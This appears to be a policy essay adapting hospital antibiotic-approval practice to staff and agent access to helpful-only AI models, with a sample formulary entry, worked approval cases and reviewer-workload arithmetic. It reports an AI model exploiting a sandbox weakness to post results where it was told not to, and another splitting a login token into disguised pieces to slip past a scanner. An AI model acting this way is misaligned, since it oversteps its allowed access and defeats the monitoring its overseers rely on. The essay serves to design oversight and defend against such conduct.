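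The comparison is good enough to use for ordinary staff. Their employer can question them, check their project and dismiss them, and they make few enough requests for people to read. The main change from hospital practice is that the most dangerous capabilities should require approval before their first use.

The hospital model fits agents less well. Preauthorization assumes a requester who understands the rule and has some reason to obey it. An agent may have neither, so the rule has to limit what the agent can reach, whatever it decides to do. The grant should belong to a named person, and the agent should receive only the part of that person's access that its task requires. Agents have one advantage over doctors as requesters, since a monitor can compare their recorded instructions with their recorded actions.

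Senior insiders are the hardest group to hold to approval rules. Hospitals have some trouble with this too, as at Virginia Commonwealth, where approvals were missing for specialists' own patients. An executive who uses a powerful model without approval may have good reasons, but the people best placed to ask about them depend on that executive for their jobs.

Outsiders can't easily fill the gap at present. Kwon and Casper note that regulators have no independent way to find out which internal systems exist or how companies use them. California's law protects certain employees who report dangers, so staff who object to an executive's actions have some protection. But companies leave the underlying test results out of the risk summaries they send to the state, and the law provides no independent way to verify those summaries.

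## A worked formulary entry for an AI capability

Hospital-style approval suits an AI company's ordinary staff better than its agents or executives. The sample entry below therefore covers the helpful-only version of an unreleased model, which ordinary staff sometimes need for testing safeguards. Anthropic's Model 2, for example, was unreleased in August 2026, and the company had no plans to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

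Some developers say they already have a rule of this kind. In a July survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), the Chinese developer Zhipu AI reported that it gave staff access to helpful-only models only when they had a research need, and for a limited time. A formulary entry must also specify which research needs qualify and who decides.

### The sample entry

The company, its "Model R" and all the numbers in this illustrative entry are fictional. An applicant must meet every condition, which avoids the ambiguity in Memorial's rule for ceftazidime/avibactam.

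| Field | Rule |
|---|---|
| Capability | Helpful-only version of Model R, an unreleased general model |
| Permitted purposes | Testing whether a named safeguard blocks harmful requests, or investigating a reported safeguard failure |
| Eligible staff | Trained employees on the safeguards and security teams; no contractors |
| Use by agents | Only for a written task under a named employee's grant; agents can't request, extend or pass on access |
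| Working environment | Sealed test environment without internet access; no further training of the model |
| Approver | A trained reviewer under a different manager, plus a subject specialist for weapons topics; for executives, a committee member from outside the company |
| Expiry | Up to 3 days for exploratory work, or 14 days for a test with a written plan; reminder one day before the end |
| Monitoring | Full logs, software that can stop a session outside its declared scope, and a weekly human check of a random sample |
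| Emergency route | The security lead on duty can give 24 hours' access during a live incident; a reviewer examines the case before the time runs out |
| Appeal | A second reviewer decides within one working day, then the committee's chair |

### Reasons for the rules

The committee lists the purposes in advance so that reviewers don't have to invent exceptions under pressure. The University of Wisconsin's hospital did the same when it restricted fluoroquinolones on two units in 2016. *Evaluation of a successful fluoroquinolone restriction intervention among high-risk patients* describes a hard stop in the ordering software, with several agreed exemptions, including one for cystic fibrosis flare-ups.

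Under the sample entry, even experts have to apply to use Model R. *Effect of Financially Punished Audit and Feedback in a Pediatric Setting* describes a similar rule at a Chinese children's hospital, where senior doctors could prescribe the middle grade of antibiotics freely but everyone needed an expert subcommittee's approval for the top grade. The entry treats Model R like a top-grade drug partly because so many of the unrecorded approvals at Virginia Commonwealth were for the specialists' own patients.

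An agent gets only what its task needs, because Vanderbilt's cabinet override showed the danger of unlocking many drugs for someone who needs one. The written task also has to take priority over any instructions the agent finds while working. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that was supposed to post its results only to the company's Slack. The public project it was working on asked contributors to submit results on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then submitted its results on GitHub.

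Hospitals confine paralysing drugs to places with the right equipment, and the sealed environment serves the same purpose. Anthropic advises outside testers to check the network settings before every evaluation and to keep access keys outside the environment. It also wants testers to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than claim that there is no internet. A model that discovers such a claim is false may start to doubt whether the systems it sees are real. The ban on further training keeps staff from making a new version not listed in the entry. Stix and colleagues similarly want no employee to be able to run large, unmonitored training jobs on an internal model.

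A trained generalist can decide most requests. In a 1990s hospital programme described in Relias Media's *Antibiotic Control Program Reduces Nosocomial Infections*, clinical pharmacists handled 81% of requests. Only senior infectious disease doctors, not trainees, could approve the rest.

The time limit depends on how much the applicant already knows. *Evaluating carbapenem restriction practices at a private hospital in Manila, Philippines* describes recommended approvals of three days before a diagnosis and seven after a laboratory confirms the infection. The pharmacist stops the carbapenem automatically unless a specialist extends the approval. The sample entry likewise gives less time to a researcher who is still exploring than to one with a written plan.

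Logging continues even when a grant relaxes other safeguards, since reviewers can't act on use that nobody recorded, as the fentanyl programme's late claims analyses showed. Until April 2026, Anthropic made the mistake of turning off both the biological weapons filters and the logging for contractors who rated its models' answers, through a setting meant only for internal use. About 50,000 people generated some 133 million exchanges over eleven months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). A later search by an AI model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate testing, and staff who read the 62 found no clearly concerning misuse. The company was probably lucky, because many of the outside vendors that vetted the contractors could not have screened out even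 a fairly unskilled attacker. The sample entry therefore excludes contractors.

The emergency route has one named person, as it did at the Vietnamese hospital, which named its department heads. The review must finish within the 24 hours because patients at Barnes-Jewish had gaps in treatment when their provisional supply ended.

The entry's appeals process follows the one in Oklahoma City, where doctors could appeal a refusal to the committee's chair. A reviewer who refuses a request must also suggest another way to do the work. *Impact of an infectious diseases specialist-led antimicrobial stewardship programmes on antibiotic use* reports that specialists at a large Korean hospital sent the prescriber a written suggestion of a suitable antibiotic whether or not they approved the order.

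### A request to approve

A researcher on the safeguards team needs to test whether a new filter catches dangerous answers about pathogens. The ordinary version of Model R would refuse most of the test questions, so the filter would have almost nothing to catch. The researcher asks for the helpful-only version for 14 days to run 400 questions from a written plan. An agent will send the questions and save the answers.

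The reviewer finds the plan in the company's project records and asks the filter's owner, who works for another manager, whether the test is real. A biology specialist must also agree. The specialist sees no need for the researcher to read 400 dangerous answers, so the software will send them straight to the filter. The researcher will get the scores and can open only the answers the filter missed.

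The plan needs about four days of computing, so the reviewer approves seven days instead of 14. The software then opens access for that researcher, that agent and those 400 questions.

On the sixth day, the researcher gets a reminder. A fault has interrupted the run, and 40 questions remain. The reviewer checks the log, sees that the agent has sent only questions from the plan, and extends the access by two days before it expires.

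### A request to refuse

An engineer on a product team applies to use the same model for a month because the ordinary version keeps refusing to help fix a network-scanning tool. The work may be legitimate, but the reviewer rejects the application because the work isn't a permitted purpose, the engineer isn't on an eligible team, and the tool needs internet access. The reviewer suggests sending the refused prompts to the team that trains the ordinary model.

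A week later a friend on the safeguards team applies for the model, giving "safeguard testing" as the purpose. The friend names no safeguard, includes no test plan, and attaches code for the same scanning tool. This is the Oklahoma City workaround, in which a doctor writes down a listed condition the patient doesn't have. The reviewer should refuse again and tell both managers. To notice the connection, the reviewer needs a record that links applications by task as well as by name.

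The committee should also count the honest applications it refuses. If many engineers apply because the ordinary model won't do routine security work, the company should fix that model. Ohio State made a similar correction when it widened its criteria for doripenem.

### The reviewers' workload

It would be impractical for the company to have people approve every request an agent sends to a restricted model. Suppose, using invented figures, that agents send 100,000 requests a day and each takes two minutes to approve. That adds up to about 3,333 hours of work a day, so the company would need more than 400 people working eight hours a day only on approvals.

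Approving projects takes far less time. If staff apply for 500 time-limited grants a week and each takes 20 minutes to review, the work takes about 167 hours a week, or four or five full-time reviewers. A company of a few thousand employees would probably need fewer grants than that. Reviewers also get ten times as long for each decision, which is enough to look up a plan and call someone.

The difference grows as agents do more. If every project sends twice as many agent requests, approving them individually takes 6,667 hours a day, while the time spent on grants stays the same. Software then has to monitor what agents do under each grant, and people can read only a small part of what it flags. Anthropic's staff read about 50 flagged records of agent activity a week, according to its risk report, as quoted by thezvi.

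### Why most refusals would be wrong

If improper requests are rare, even a careful reviewer will refuse more proper requests than improper ones. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 10 of every 1,000 requests are improper. The reviewer refuses 80% of those, or eight, and mistakenly refuses 5% of the 990 proper requests, or about 50. Only about one in seven of the reviewer's refusals is then correct.

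In general, the share of refusals that are right is:

ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

Here p is the share of requests that are improper, s is the share of improper requests the reviewer refuses, and f is the share of proper requests the reviewer refuses. Catching all ten improper requests would raise the result only from 14% to 17%, while cutting mistaken refusals from 5% to 1% of proper requests would raise it to 45%. A company therefore gains more accuracy by making it easy for honest staff to prove their case than by making reviewers more suspicious.

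A refusal alone shouldn't count against an employee, because at 500 requests a week, about 25 people would be wrongly refused. About one improper request a week would get through, and the monitoring exists partly to catch it.

A second reviewer would overturn many wrong refusals, but also some correct ones. If an equally skilled reviewer rechecks all 58 refusals and makes independent mistakes, about nine refusals remain, and roughly 70% of them are correct. But the number of improper requests approved rises from two to nearly four. Anthropic's automated monitoring involves a similar trade-off. According to thezvi, a second stage of filtering reduced false alarms about 185-fold, but in two cases it also discarded most of the true alarms.

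Two reviewers who read the same file will probably make some of the same mistakes, so the real improvement would be smaller. An appeal works better when the applicant can bring new evidence.

### Signed confirmations

A company could get much of that evidence automatically. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) proposes that an agent should have no power to carry out a high-risk action until independent sources have confirmed the necessary facts. The proposal is modelled on an older practice in human institutions. For example, a doctor who prescribes a controlled drug needs a valid licence and a check for drug interactions, and can't supply either alone.

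Applied to the pathogen test, the scheme would work as follows:

1. The researcher declares the request, and the approval system gives it a unique number and lists the confirmations it needs.
2. The training office confirms that the researcher is qualified, the filter's owner confirms the test plan, and a separate program confirms that the environment has no internet connection.
3. Each source signs its confirmation with its own secret key. The signature covers the facts, the request number and an expiry time, so nobody can alter the confirmation or reuse it for another request.
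4. The system checks that every confirmation is present, genuine and current, and then applies a fixed rule. If anything is missing, it refuses.
5. If the request passes, the system opens only the access described in the request and records the decision in a log that reveals later tampering.

A hospital approver on the telephone often relies on the caller's account of the laboratory results. A signed result sent directly from the laboratory would remove that source of error. Similar confirmations in a company would mainly help honest applicants, the group with the largest gain in the base-rate arithmetic.

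Salfeld-Nebgen offers a working demonstration rather than a trial with real staff, and acknowledges its limits. A signature proves that a source made a statement, but the statement may be false, and anyone who steals the key can sign anything. Facts can change between the check and the use, so the expiry time has to be short. Someone still has to decide which actions are risky enough to need confirmation and whether the rule is sensible.

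The sources also have to be independent in practice. If the filter's owner and the project office both rely on a page the researcher wrote, their signatures add very little to the researcher's own word.

A signature cannot confirm why someone wants access. A researcher can run a real test for a bad reason, and an agent can divide a harmful goal into steps that each pass review. OpenAI saw a small example of this splitting when a scanner blocked its long-running model from using a login token. The model split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them later, so the scanner never detected the whole token. OpenAI paused access to the model and added a monitor that follows the entire session and can halt it. The sample entry needs that kind of monitor as well as the confirmations.

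### Measures that would show failure

The committee should decide what would count as failure before it issues the first grant.

| Problem | What to count | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Staff wait for gaps in cover | Requests by hour, compared with use of unrestricted models | Emergency requests cluster just after reviewers go home |
| Use continues past expiry | Sessions after the end date, and exemptions without one | Any case at all |
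| Staff shift to unlisted models | Use of all models with similar abilities | Use rises where monitoring is weaker |
| Safety work slows down | Time from request to first use, and tests that staff abandon | Safeguard tests start late or never |

The comparison with unrestricted models matters because a team may just be busy in the evening. Researchers who studied late antibiotic orders also compared restricted drugs with unrestricted ones.

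There should be no use past expiry, because software can end access on time. Kim and colleagues found overruns at a hospital that relied on people to notice expiry. At an AI company, a single case would mean that the software had failed or someone had bypassed it.

A shift to other models isn't always bad, so the committee should name acceptable substitutes in advance. MDedge, a medical news service, reported on a hospital where quinolone use fell by 81% and ceftazidime use by 37% over five years, while use of the hospital's chosen replacements rose. Increased use of a chosen substitute can mean the rule is working, but the committee should investigate if use rises for a model nobody considered.

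Delay deserves as much attention as misuse. If the restriction delays a safeguard test by two weeks, the company may release the model with a weaker filter, leaving the public less safe. The committee should look at the slowest tenth of requests as well as the typical one, since an average can hide a few tests that waited for weeks.

Someone outside the company should see some of these figures too. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, from the policy research group IAPS, proposes that developers write a risk report whenever they start using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. Under its proposal, signs of insider threats would go mainly to regulators, in confidence. Confidential reporting would also suit the figures on gaps in cover, because publishing them would tell staff when nobody is watching.
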